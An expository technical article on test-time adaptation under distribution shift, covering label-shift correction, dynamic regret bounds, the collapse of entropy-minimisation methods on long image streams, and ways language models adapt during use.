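Because each class still looks the same under label shift, software can recover the new class frequencies without a single new label.

Suppose a test for a disease has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags nine in ten people who are ill, and a false-positive rate of 10%. In the training data, 10% of patients were ill, and the test flagged 18%. This month it flags 42%. If π is the current share of patients who are ill, then

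0.42 = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π)

which gives π = 0.40. The raw figure of 42% happens to be close, but at the training prevalence the raw figure of 18% was nearly twice the truth.

The new prevalence also changes what each individual score means. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each class has to be multiplied by its new frequency divided by its old one, and the results rescaled to add up to 1:

p_new(y|x) ∝ [p_new(y) / p_old(y)] · p_old(y|x)

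Illness is now four times as common (0.40/0.10) and health two thirds as common (0.60/0.90), so each patient's odds of illness rise by a factor of six. For a patient with a score of 0.5, the odds go from 1 to 1 to 6 to 1, a probability of about 0.86. A score of 0.2 becomes 0.6, which may change the decision. This correction does not change the model's weights.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended this calculation to any number of classes and any classifier. (Epidemiologists had used a version of the estimator in 1966.) They record how often the classifier predicts each class for each true class in a table called the confusion matrix, C. The shares of predictions on new data equal C times the unknown class frequencies, which can be found by solving a set of linear equations. The method requires that each class looks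 the same as before, that every class in the new data also occurred in training, and that C is invertible, meaning that no class's pattern of predictions is a weighted sum of the others'.

The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, but a weak one makes the prevalence estimate noisy. With 100 patients, chance moves the flagged share by about 5 percentage points. Solving for the prevalence π divides this error by the gap between sensitivity and false-positive rate, here 0.8, so the estimate is uncertain by about 6 points. For a test with 55% sensitivity and a 45% false-positive rate, the gap is 0.1 and the uncertainty is about 50 points. Correcting the individual scores also requires the original probabilities to be accurate.

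The larger risk is that the assumption is wrong. Suppose the prevalence is still 10%, but a new scanner has raised the false-positive rate to about 37%. The test again flags 42% of patients. In training, a flagged patient had a 50% chance of being ill. The label-shift correction raises this to 86%, but the true figure with the new scanner is 21%. The correction moves the probability in the wrong direction, and the flagged share can't reveal the error because it is the same as if prevalence had risen.

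Jhawar and Wang prove a counterpart to this result for methods that re-estimate averages. In their model, inputs from two equally common classes cluster around −2 and +2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier's cut-off is zero. If both clusters move to the right by 1, moving the cut-off to the new overall mean lowers the error from 8.0% to 2.3%. But the overall mean is also 1 if the clusters stay put and the positive class grows to 75% of the data. Moving the cut-off to 1 then raises the error from 2.3% to 11.9%, because the best cut-off is now slightly below zero. A batch containing only cats is an extreme case of the same problem. In this example, a histogram of the inputs would distinguish the two cases, because the clusters move in one and only change size in the other.

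Richer evidence resolves some ambiguities, while others require labels, though perhaps only a few. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes a test for a correction that someone has already proposed, for example based on domain knowledge. Labelled outcomes arrive one at a time, and the operator can stop whenever the evidence is strong enough, without fixing the number of labels in advance.

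### How long a memory?

Even when the assumption is right, the prevalence may keep changing. An estimate based on the last ten patients is more current than one based on the last thousand, but noisier.

A simple model makes the trade-off exact. Suppose a quantity moves by d at every step, and each observation of it has random error with standard deviation s. The estimate is the average of the last w observations. Averaging reduces the variance of the noise to s²/w. But the average observation in the window is about w/2 steps old, so the estimate lags by about dw/2, and the square of this is d²w²/4. The mean squared error is therefore

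E(w) ≈ s²/w + d²w²/4

The slope of E with respect to w is −s²/w² + d²w/2. Setting it to zero gives the best window:

w = (2s²/d²)^(1/3)

With s = 1 and d = 0.01, the quantity moves by a hundredth of the noise at each step, yet the best window is only about 27 observations.

| Observations averaged | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.201 |
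| 27 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.260 |
| 300 | 0.003 | 2.250 | 2.253 |

A fixed estimate that was exactly right at the start is off by 1 after 100 steps, so its squared error is also 1, about 18 times that of the best window. For the first 23 steps, however, the fixed estimate is more accurate than the best window. An average over 300 observations soon does far worse than the best window, even though it looks like the cautious choice.

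At the best window, the error is about 1.19 s^(4/3) d^(2/3). If the drift becomes eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long, and even with that window the error is four times as large. The learning rate plays a similar role in gradient-based adaptation, because larger steps give recent batches more influence relative to older ones.

Noise also sets a minimum size for shifts worth following. In Jhawar and Wang's model with clusters at −2 and +2, moving the cut-off to the mean of a batch of n inputs helps only if the clusters have moved by more than about √5/√n, which is 0.5 for a batch of 20. For smaller shifts, the error in estimating the shift does more harm than the shift itself.

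### Regret against a moving target

Real data don't drift at a constant speed. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, allow any pattern of change, sudden or gradual, as long as the total is limited. In each of T rounds, a learner chooses a setting X_t, such as the parameters of a model, and pays a cost f_t(X_t). Their measure of failure is the dynamic regret, the extra cost compared with an oracle that knows the best setting x_t* for every round:

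Regret = Σ [f_t(X_t) − f_t(x_t*)]

The older measure, static regret, compares the learner with the best single setting for the whole period. This can be a poor standard when the best setting changes. In one of their examples, which lasts T rounds, the loss per round is x² in the first half and x² − 2x in the second. The best single setting, x = 0.5, is not optimal in any round, and its total loss is T/4 higher than that of switching from 0 to 1 halfway through.

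The limit on change is the variation budget V_T. For each round, take the largest difference between the new cost function and the previous one at any setting. The sum of these differences must not exceed V_T. Besbes and colleagues proved that the lowest regret a learner can guarantee is then of order

V_T^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

"Of order" means up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, a budget of 10 gives an average regret per round of about 0.22 over 1,000 rounds and about 0.02 over a million. If V_T grows in proportion to T, no method can make the average regret fall towards zero.

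A learner can achieve this rate by restarting an ordinary gradient method every Δ rounds. Learning from noisy data adds an extra loss of about √Δ per restart, or T/√Δ in total, and using one setting while the target moves adds at most about 2ΔV_T in total. As with the averaging window, a longer Δ reduces the loss from noise but increases the loss from lag. The two balance when Δ is of order (T/V_T)^(2/3). For a budget of 0.01 per round, this is about 22 rounds, close to the window of 27 in the drifting-mean example, and both lengths shrink by the same power as drift speeds up.

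The guarantee requires the costs to be convex (roughly bowl-shaped), with bounded values and slopes, and the best setting to lie inside the allowed region. Choosing Δ requires at least an approximate value of V_T. After each round, the learner must also receive the gradient of the true cost, with noise that averages out to zero. If the costs curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, the rate improves to √(V_T · T).

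Researchers are relaxing the convexity condition, which neural networks don't meet. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) covers non-convex losses and limits the total change in the gradients instead. The condition on feedback is harder to meet. A gradient from a random batch is right on average when the labels are correct, but gradients computed from the model's own confidence need not be, and averaging more of them does not remove the error they share.

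Label shift is the case where unlabelled feedback can be right on average. *Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) applies the confusion-matrix calculation to each input as it arrives. In the disease example, a flagged patient gives an estimated prevalence of (1 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1.125, and an unflagged one gives (0 − 0.1)/0.8 = −0.125. Neither is a possible prevalence, but when 42% of patients are flagged, the estimates average exactly 0.40. The method then averages these noisy estimates over periods when the class frequencies appear to change little, and reweights the fixed classifier's predictions accordingly.

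Baby and colleagues proved that this method has a dynamic regret of order V_T^(1/3) · T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors and a further term of order √T. V_T is now the total change in class frequencies. They also proved that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The learner doesn't need to know V_T, and the classifier can be a neural network or a decision tree. An earlier method, from *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022), updated the model's weights by gradient descent and so needed the expected loss to be convex.

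In one simulation, classifiers received ten CIFAR-10 images at each of 1,000 steps, while the class frequencies rose and fell in a sine wave. The fixed classifier had an error of 16%. The method of Baby and colleagues, which estimates the frequencies, reduced the error to 11%, about half the improvement achieved by an oracle that knew the true frequencies and had an error of 5.8%. An earlier method without the same guarantee also had an error of 11%, which suggests that the guarantee matters more for protection against unfavourable streams than for accuracy on this one.

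### When the feedback is biased

Most test-time adaptation has to use a substitute loss ψ in place of the true loss ℓ. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, express the quality of the substitute as a condition on the two gradients:

⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

The left side is the same kind of inner product that Sun and colleagues measured for the rotation task. A large α means that a step on the substitute reliably lowers the true loss, and ζ allows for systematic disagreement between the two. Once adaptation has minimised ψ, the gradient of ψ is zero, and the condition allows ‖∇ℓ‖² to be as large as ζ/α. The true loss may still be reducible, but the substitute no longer provides a direction for reducing it, which leaves a floor on the error that more time or data cannot remove.

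Zhou and colleagues also ask how long a model takes to recover from a shift, since a low average regret can conceal a long run of bad predictions. They count the batches needed until the excess error stays below a target ε with high probability. When ζ is zero, any gradient-based method of this kind needs a number of batches of at least order

C / (B α² ε)

where B is the batch size and C measures how strongly successive inputs depend on one another. Taking one ordinary gradient step per batch comes within a logarithmic factor of this, so cleverer optimisation has little left to gain under these assumptions. Halving α quadruples the recovery time.

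Correlation between images also lengthens it. If the dependence between images falls to a quarter with each additional image, C is 5, and a batch of 64 carries about as much information as 13 independent images. In experiments, correlation also worsened the direction of the updates. On the standard shuffled versions of CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, Zhou and colleagues measured positive alignment, and Tent improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions. Under strong temporal correlation, the alignment became negative and Tent collapsed.

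## Why does adaptation that helps at first often end in collapse?

Even on well-shuffled images, many methods raise accuracy for a few hundred batches and then, if they run long enough, become less accurate than the unadapted source model. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) calls this drop below the source model collapse. Earlier tests had mostly missed it because they stopped too soon.

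### A stream of 7.5 million images

The usual long test joined the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity 5 into one sequence of 750,000 images. The corruptions change abruptly and differ greatly in difficulty, so accuracy can fall because the model is collapsing or just because the next corruption is harder.

Press and colleagues built a longer and steadier test, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC). Every image gets two corruptions. One weakens in steps of a quarter of a severity level while the other strengthens, so that zoom blur, for example, slowly gives way to snow. To control the difficulty, they first measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 on each combination, which took more than 463 million corrupted images. They then chose sequences of combinations that keep its accuracy nearly constant, at about 34% on the easy setting, 17% on the medium one and 2% on the hard one.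 Each setting has nine runs of 7.5 million images each, covering three speeds of change and three orders of corruptions.

The table gives the average accuracy of ResNet-50, in per cent. ETA is EATA without the penalty for moving away from the source weights. RDumb is ETA with the source weights restored every 1,000 batches.

| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
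| Fixed source model | 18.0 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 31.5 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA looks slightly better than EATA on the shorter test, but its accuracy falls to 1.1% on the medium setting of CCC. Re-estimating the statistics from scratch for each batch beats the fixed model in every setting.

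EATA's stability depended on the network. With a vision transformer on the medium setting, it averaged 38.5% accuracy, below the source model's 42.0%, while RDumb reached 50.2%. On the shorter test, EATA had beaten the source model, 44.4% to 40.1%.

Whether a model collapses depends on the dataset and settings as well as the length of the run. Press and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C for 100 million images without collapse. But *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tent was only 20.1% accurate over 20 passes through the same corruptions, compared with 56.5% for the source model. Differences in settings such as the learning rate probably explain the gap between the two studies, so a stable run in one configuration is weak evidence that another will be stable.

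### Tight clusters in the wrong place

Tent was built on the finding that confident predictions are more often right. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters by removing images that the model classified correctly from the adaptation data. They ran Tent on photographs with moderate Gaussian noise and measured accuracy on separate images with the same noise. Accuracy rose by 12.4 percentage points when Tent adapted to all the images. It still rose by 10.5 points when they removed the 45% of images that the model had initially classified correctly, and by 7.9 points when they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses.

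Strengthening correct answers therefore can't be the main source of the gain. The researchers looked instead at the embeddings, the lists of numbers a network computes for each image just before classifying it. Over 50,000 updates, they tracked how tightly the embeddings of 16 classes clustered and how far the clusters lay from the average embeddings of clean images.

At first the clusters tighten and stay close to the clean classes, and accuracy rises. Later they drift away, and accuracy falls. The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases in both phases, so tightness alone doesn't distinguish success from failure. During the decline, accuracy tended to fall more when the clusters drifted further (a correlation of −0.79). This makes sense because Tent doesn't change the final layer, whose boundaries fit the clean embeddings. If a compact cluster moves across one of those boundaries,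 the whole cluster gets the wrong label.

Learning from wrong predictions doesn't always work, though. In *ZeroSiam*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) adapted five networks that lack batch normalisation, one image at a time, using only misclassified images at severity 5. Tent lowered their average accuracy from 29.0% to 21.7%. One vision transformer's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 42.9% on blurred images but fell from 8.1% to 0.2% on noisy ones. Presumably the clustering helps only while an image's embedding is still fairly near the right class.

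Press and colleagues reproduced both outcomes in a model small enough to plot. The data are two clouds of points in a plane, one for each class. A corruption rotates them slightly and adds noise, mostly at right angles to the line between the classes. The classifier has a normalisation layer and one linear layer, and Tent adjusts only the two scales in the normalisation layer. With moderate noise, accuracy rises and stays high. With much stronger noise, the scales reach the values that give the best accuracy, then move on to values that give lower entropy and lower accuracy.

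A simplified version shows why it doesn't stop. Let the logit be

z = a·s + b·n

where s is the part of the input that depends on the class and n is noise. Entropy falls as z moves away from zero in either direction, whichever term moves it. If b is slightly above zero, z tends to have the same sign as n, so while the predictions are still doubtful, a step that enlarges z also enlarges b. The noise then has more influence on the next prediction. The loss contains nothing that identifies s as the useful part.

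The adapted weights kept growing in both the small model and a ResNet-50. On the ResNet-50, the growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed, so monitoring the size of the weights would not have revealed the problem in time.

### How one class takes over

A model that labels every photograph "geyser" with complete certainty minimises entropy perfectly. This is called the trivial solution, and some image corruptions push a model towards it before adaptation starts. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, found that before adaptation a ResNet-50 labelled 25.5% of photographs in heavy fog as geysers, although only 0.2% showed one. This may be because fog looks like steam. After entropy minimisation, the model labelled 99.3% of the photographs as geysers.

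The same thing happened with slides of breast tissue, about half of which contained tumours. A classifier trained at one hospital was mildly biased at a second, where it labelled 62.8% of slides as normal, and entropy minimisation brought this down to 52.4%, close to the truth. At a third hospital the bias was severe. The classifier initially labelled 85.0% of slides as normal, and the same procedure made it collapse to labelling 100% as normal, so it missed every tumour.

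Once all the images in a batch have the same most probable class, the arithmetic leaves no other result. The entropy H of a prediction is an average of −ln p over the classes, weighted by their probabilities, so it cannot be less than −ln of the largest probability. The largest probability is therefore at least e^(−H). Averaged over the batch, this gives

share of the leading class ≥ e^(−L)

where L is the mean entropy that the method is minimising. At L = 1 the leading class has at least 37% of the total probability, and at L = 0.1 it has at least 90%. Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, proved this bound for vision-language models such as CLIP. Corruption makes the embeddings of different images more alike in these models, so whichever class description lies nearest to their common direction comes first for many images at once.

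Pseudo-labels can produce the same outcome through accumulated errors. In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) simulated two classes of numbers centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The model started with the correct centres. It labelled ten numbers at a time and moved each estimated centre 5% of the way towards the average of the numbers newly assigned to that class. They changed 10% of the correct labels for the upper class to the lower one. These numbers pulled the lower centre up, which raised the cut-off between the classes and caused the model to mislabel more numbers by itself. Eventually the lower class covered all the data, with its centre at 1. Without the changed labels, the model stayed accurate.

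Their analysis implies that similar classes merge more easily, and a real network behaved this way. After 20 passes through CIFAR-10-C, it had collapsed and labelled nearly every animal as a deer and most vehicles as aeroplanes.

The decline can be slow to appear. When Hoang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times, with images of the same class tending to arrive together, EATA's error was 60.4% on the first pass and 59.3% on the second. The error then rose to 72.6% by the fourth pass and 99.0% by the last, while the source model's error was 82.0%. TRIBE, a more elaborate method, seemed stable on CIFAR-10-C for 20 passes but broke down when the researchers extended the test to 40.

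A related problem is forgetting, in which later updates destroy earlier abilities. It can begin while overall accuracy is still good. Sójka and colleagues counted the images that the source model classified correctly but the adapted model got wrong. For CoTTA, this count kept rising over repeated passes, even on streams where CoTTA was still the most accurate method they tested.

### What a reset costs

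Restoring the source weights removes all accumulated errors. RDumb can do this regularly without losing much accuracy because ETA learns quickly. In the tests by Press and colleagues, ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. On four corruptions set aside for tuning, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 batches, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000. The interval hardly matters once it is long enough, although choosing it this way requires labelled data.

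A reset also discards any useful adaptation. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, compared RDumb's accuracy over the ten batches before and after each reset on the hard setting of CCC. About 60% of resets raised accuracy, by an average of 4.3 points. The other 40% lowered it by an average of 11.6 points, and the model then needed 214 batches to recover, about a fifth of the interval between resets. Averaged over all resets, accuracy initially falls by about 2 points, so resetting helps overall only by preventing larger losses later.

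Their alternative, ASR, resets when predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than their running average. It restores only the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin, extending to more layers when the predictions are more concentrated. A penalty then pulls important weights back towards their averages from before the reset. Harmful resets were almost as common, at 38%, but each caused a drop of only 2.5 points, and recovery took 32 batches.

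Lim and colleagues tested ASR on CCC, repeated ImageNet-C corruptions and a set of drawings, paintings and other image styles, using ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. ETA with ASR scored 41.9% on the medium setting of CCC, compared with 39.4% for periodic resets, and 17.1% on the hard setting, compared with 9.8%. The gain was largest on the hard setting, a small part of which they had used to tune ASR. ASR also did better than fixed resets when each corruption lasted for a random number of batches. In that test, fixed resets slightly lowered the accuracy of ROID on the hard setting, from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%.

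### Anchors

There is surprisingly poor evidence that keeping the adapted weights close to those of a sound source model prevents collapse. When EATA became less accurate than the source model on a vision transformer, Press and colleagues tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the source weights. Multiplying the penalty by 1.5 lowered accuracy from 38.5% to 27.8%, and doubling it lowered accuracy to 16.5%.

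Hoang and colleagues found much the same over 20 passes of ImageNet-C. Their basic method had an average error of 93.4%, and adding a fixed penalty on the distance from the source weights left it at about 93%. A penalty on departures from the source model's predictions reduced the error to 68.1%. The weight penalty may have helped so little because a small change in the weights can alter predictions a great deal.

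Their full method, PeTTA, also measures how far the embeddings of each class have moved from their original positions. The further they move, the more it strengthens the anchor and slows the updates. PeTTA reduced the average error to 60.5% and did not collapse in 20 passes, but it requires statistics from the source data. Other groups have had less success with PeTTA. On CCC streams where the source model scores about 17%, Hoang and colleagues reported about 36% accuracy, Lim and colleagues measured 22.6%, and Sójka and colleagues measured 13.4%, which counts as collapse.

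The survey by Maharana and colleagues treats slowly changing teachers, such as CoTTA's, as a protection against collapse. Sójka and colleagues argue that they only delay it. After n updates, the teacher's weights are

θ_teacher = βⁿ θ_source + (1 − β) Σ βⁿ⁻ⁱ θ_student,i

where the sum runs over all past versions of the student. With the usual β of 0.999, the source model's own share is less than 1% after 5,000 updates. From then on the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, including their errors, and it supplies the labels for the next student.

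The proposed remedy is to set β to 1, so that the teacher's learned weights never change. The student can still improve because it has to match the teacher while the two receive differently distorted versions of the same image. In a test using only CoTTA's loss, accuracy with a teacher that kept updating was 27.3% on one pass of ImageNet-C and 7.9% over 20 passes. With a frozen teacher, it was 28.8% on one pass and 31.3% over 20.

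The researchers then froze the teachers in four published methods and ran the modified methods on CCC and on 20 passes of CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C and two collections of drawings and other renditions. The table gives some of the percentage accuracies for batches of 64.

| Method | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC | Average of five streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed source model | 18.0 | 16.8 | 36.4 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 31.4 | 27.3 | 46.4 |
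| CoTTA, moving teacher | 52.8 | 8.3 | 42.7 |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 35.4 | 26.3 | 45.1 |
| RDumb | 41.7 | 37.0 | 53.3 |

Freezing CoTTA's teacher prevents the collapse on CCC but lowers accuracy by 17.4 points on ImageNet-C, where the moving teacher was still doing well after 20 passes. The frozen version is also slightly worse on average than only re-estimating the statistics. The best method with a frozen teacher averaged 50.4%, below RDumb. But with batches of ten, it scored 48.8% to RDumb's 46.2%, so frozen teachers may be most useful where batches have to be small.

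### Changing what the model optimises

Other recent proposals target the bias directly. Nielen and colleagues keep a running estimate of how often the model predicts each class and divide each image's entropy loss by the estimate for its predicted class, so the dominant class no longer controls the update. For example, if a two-class model labels 85% of slides as normal, each slide labelled normal gets a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85), or about 0.59, and each slide labelled as a tumour gets about 3.33.

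Tests of this correction covered tissue slides, mammograms and brain scans as well as ImageNet-C. On the breast tissue slides, it raised a ResNet-50's score from 87.4% to 96.5%, while Tent reached only 87.9%. On brain scans, it slightly lowered a small vision transformer's score, from 37.2% to 36.5%.

The method treats a dominant class as an error, but sometimes the data do contain mostly one class. When ImageNet-C images arrived sorted by class, a vision transformer reached 42.2% accuracy with the correction, compared with 53.0% with Tent. Averaging the class frequencies over a longer period raised the correction's accuracy to 56.2%.

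CAMA instead estimates a reference mix of classes from the first few batches. It uses the model's ranking of the classes rather than their probabilities, because corruption distorts the ranking less. During adaptation, a penalty keeps the average prediction close to this mix. Kang and Guo tested seven vision-language models on three corruption benchmarks, mostly with a reset at each new corruption, and CAMA was the most accurate method in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark. The reference mix stays fixed, so it could become misleading if the true class frequencies later changed. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) similarly adds penalties to SAR that discourage redundant features and lopsided use of the classes.

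ZeroSiam inserts a small linear layer just before the classifier, which at first passes its input through unchanged. The network makes two predictions for each image, one through the new layer and one around it. Training lowers the entropy of the first and penalises disagreement with the second. The new layer quickly learns crude shortcuts, such as enlarging every logit or favouring one class, and the penalty on the resulting disagreement restrains them. The loss would still be zero if both predictions gave the same certain answer for every image, so the method prevents collapse only if training never reaches that state. Chen and colleagues prove that some entropy remains, but only under additional assumptions.

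Their experiments support the design across five image networks, and they report gains for a language model on mathematics problems. When adapting only on misclassified images, ZeroSiam raised average accuracy from 29.0% to 52.0%, while Tent fell to 21.7% in the same test. On a shuffled mixture of all 15 corruptions, ZeroSiam averaged 44.2%, compared with 29.9% without adaptation and 14.3% for Tent. That mixture contains 750,000 images, a tenth as many as one CCC run.

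## How do language models adapt while they are in use?

When image classifiers collapse while adapting, it is because nothing in their data corrects them. Language models can get corrections from text, because their basic task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the text shows which token actually came next. Several methods use the text a user types in this way to update the model's weights during use. A language model can also adapt with its weights fixed, through the text it reads.

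### Learning from the context

A user can teach a model a task by typing a few solved examples, x₁, y₁ to x_k, y_k, followed by a new input. The model then samples its answer from

y_new ~ LM( · | x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k, x_new)

Language models can adapt to a task from examples placed in their context, which is called in-context learning. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Damani and colleagues measured its effect on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult tasks such as matching brackets and putting adjectives in order. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model, scored 40.9% without examples and 50.5% with ten examples of each task.

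The examples influence the answer through attention layers. For every token, such a layer computes three lists of numbers: a key k, a value v and a query q. It stores the keys and values, and its output for token t is a weighted average of the values stored so far:

z_t = Σ a_s v_s, where a_s = exp(k_s · q_t) / Σ_r exp(k_r · q_t)

Tokens whose keys match the query get most of the attention weight, so the model can use solved bracket puzzles earlier in the text to solve a new one. The learned weights that produce the keys, values and queries stay the same. But the model stores a key and a value for every token and compares each new query with all the stored keys, so the 100,000th token needs about 100 times as many comparisons as the 1,000th.

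According to Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn*, written around the start of 2026, several companies offer models that accept one to two million tokens. Two million tokens is about 25 novels, which raises the question of when updating the weights is still worthwhile.

### Written memory

A context normally lasts for one conversation. Information kept in an external store can carry over to the next, because software copies the passages that match a new question into the context. Meta researchers introduced this method in 2020 as retrieval-augmented generation. Web search in ChatGPT and Gemini works this way. *Transformer* describes the memory of Anthropic's Claude as a separate database of information from chats, which Claude can consult when needed.

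This suits new facts, such as the shop's shorter refund period, but it depends on the search. If the search misses the relevant note, the model answers as if the note did not exist. Skills are also harder to write down than facts. A note can record that the model keeps making a certain mistake, but the model, whose weights are fixed, may lack the ability to avoid it.

### Training on the examples in the prompt

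The solved examples in a prompt come with correct answers, so they can also serve as training data. Akyürek and colleagues tried this on ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each ARC puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and asks for the result of applying the rule to a new grid. The procedure for each puzzle is:

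1. The program hides the answer to one of the solved pairs and leaves the others as examples, which makes a small practice puzzle. It does this for every pair.
2. It multiplies the practice puzzles by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids and changing the order of the examples.
3. It trains a small adapter on them with a few gradient steps.
4. The adapted model solves several transformed versions of the real puzzle. The program reverses the transformations and takes a vote.
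5. The next puzzle gets a new adapter.

The adapter is of a common type called LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the thin matrices are 64 numbers wide, the adapter has about 0.5 million numbers, 3% of the 16.8 million in W. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

On the 400 puzzles of ARC's public evaluation set, this raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 18.3% to 47.1%. The researchers had already trained the baseline on synthetic puzzles, so the gain is not just from learning the format, but some of it probably comes from the voting in step 4, which does not change the weights. The same procedure reached 53.0% when applied to another team's model.

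In tests on 80 puzzles, a smaller model solved 38% fewer than with the full method when it was trained on the solved pairs one at a time, without the others as context. It solved 55% fewer without the transformations and 24% fewer when all the puzzles shared one adapter.

The comparison on BIG-Bench Hard is cleaner because it involved no voting or preparatory training. With the same ten examples available, training on them raised the score from 50.5% to 57.8%. Twelve of the 27 tasks improved by at least two points, but two got worse by at least two points, including evaluating logical expressions, where the score fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

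ARC comes close to a real distribution shift, since each puzzle has its own rule, which the model has to work out from a handful of examples. Models can also handle this shift without updating their weights. In the same comparison, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 82.8%.

### A small model inside a layer

Attention takes more memory and computation as the text gets longer. Another line of work addresses this by replacing the store of keys and values with a small model of fixed size, and training that model on the text as the main model reads it. Researchers call the small model's parameters fast weights. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a layer that works this way. Yu Sun was also the first author of the rotation method for images.

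For each token x_t, three fixed matrices produce a key k_t = θ_K x_t, a value v_t = θ_V x_t and a query q_t = θ_Q x_t. The small model f, with weights W, practises predicting the value from the key. Its loss is the squared error:

ℓ(W; x_t) = ‖f(k_t; W) − v_t‖²

The layer takes a gradient step on this loss and then applies the updated model to the query to get its output:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t)

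z_t = f(q_t; W_t)

In the simplest version, f multiplies its input by a matrix, so f(k; W) = Wk. The update is then

W_t = W_{t−1} − 2η(W_{t−1}k_t − v_t)k_tᵀ

The term in brackets is the prediction error. The update is larger for more surprising tokens and is zero when the small model already predicts the value correctly.

A small example shows how such a layer stores information and loses it. Each key has two numbers, each value has one, and W starts at (0, 0) with η = 0.5. The first token has the key (1, 0) and the value 5. The prediction is 0, the error is −5, and W becomes (5, 0), so the query (1, 0) now returns 5. The second token has a similar key, (0.6, 0.8), and the value 1. The prediction is 3, the error is 2, and W becomes (5, 0) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, −1.6). The second key now correctly returns 1, but the first returns 3.8 instead of 5. If the second key had been (0, 1), at right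 angles to the first, the first key would still return 5. With thousands of tokens and a small W, such interference is unavoidable.

What the layer stores therefore depends on the keys and values, which are produced by matrices that developers train in advance. They run the updates of W on ordinary text, measure how well the whole network predicts the next token, and adjust θ_K, θ_V and θ_Q to improve its predictions. After release, these matrices stay fixed while W changes with every text. W is reset to the same W₀ for each new text, so the adaptation is episodic.

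Sun and colleagues compared the new layers with Mamba, a design that also compresses earlier text into a state of fixed size, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. On texts of 2,000 tokens, the two performed about equally. On longer texts the new layers did better, and their predictions kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, while Mamba's stopped improving after 16,000. A version with a small neural network as f showed more promise on long texts than the matrix version but was slow, mainly because it took time to move data in and out of memory.

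Google's Titans, from December 2024, is a well-known related approach. According to Transformer, its small memory module updates its weights when something surprising happens, while the core model stays frozen.

### Practising on the next token

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, dropped the exercise with keys and values and trained on the next token itself. The loss is the one that language models normally train on:

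ℓ_t(W) = −log p(x_t | earlier tokens; W)

The model has 3 billion parameters, and its attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step to reduce its prediction errors, so it takes about 128 steps over a text of 128,000 tokens. Only certain layers in the last quarter of the network change. Each of these layers sits beside a frozen layer that preserves knowledge from the original training.

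Training a model on the text it is reading is an old idea called dynamic evaluation. In a small test by Tandon and colleagues, the traditional version hardly helped, because ordinary training produces weights that predict well without further updates, and these are not necessarily a good starting point for updating. They therefore included the updates in training. For each training text, the program runs all the gradient steps, then adjusts the initial weights to reduce the loss measured during those steps.

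On books of 128,000 tokens, the adapting model predicted the text slightly better than a model of the same size with attention to the whole text, and it processed the books 2.7 times as fast. Much of the advantage in prediction came early in the text. Some of it appeared in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so adaptation cannot have caused that part directly. The researchers suggest that the initial weights can specialise in the beginning of a text because later weights will handle the rest.

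The adapting model is poor at exact recall. When asked to find a pass-key hidden in 128,000 tokens, it succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the model with full attention. Its gradient steps keep information that helps predict the text in general, and the pass-key is an irrelevant number that doesn't help. Training was also 3.4 times slower on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length developers use for most training.

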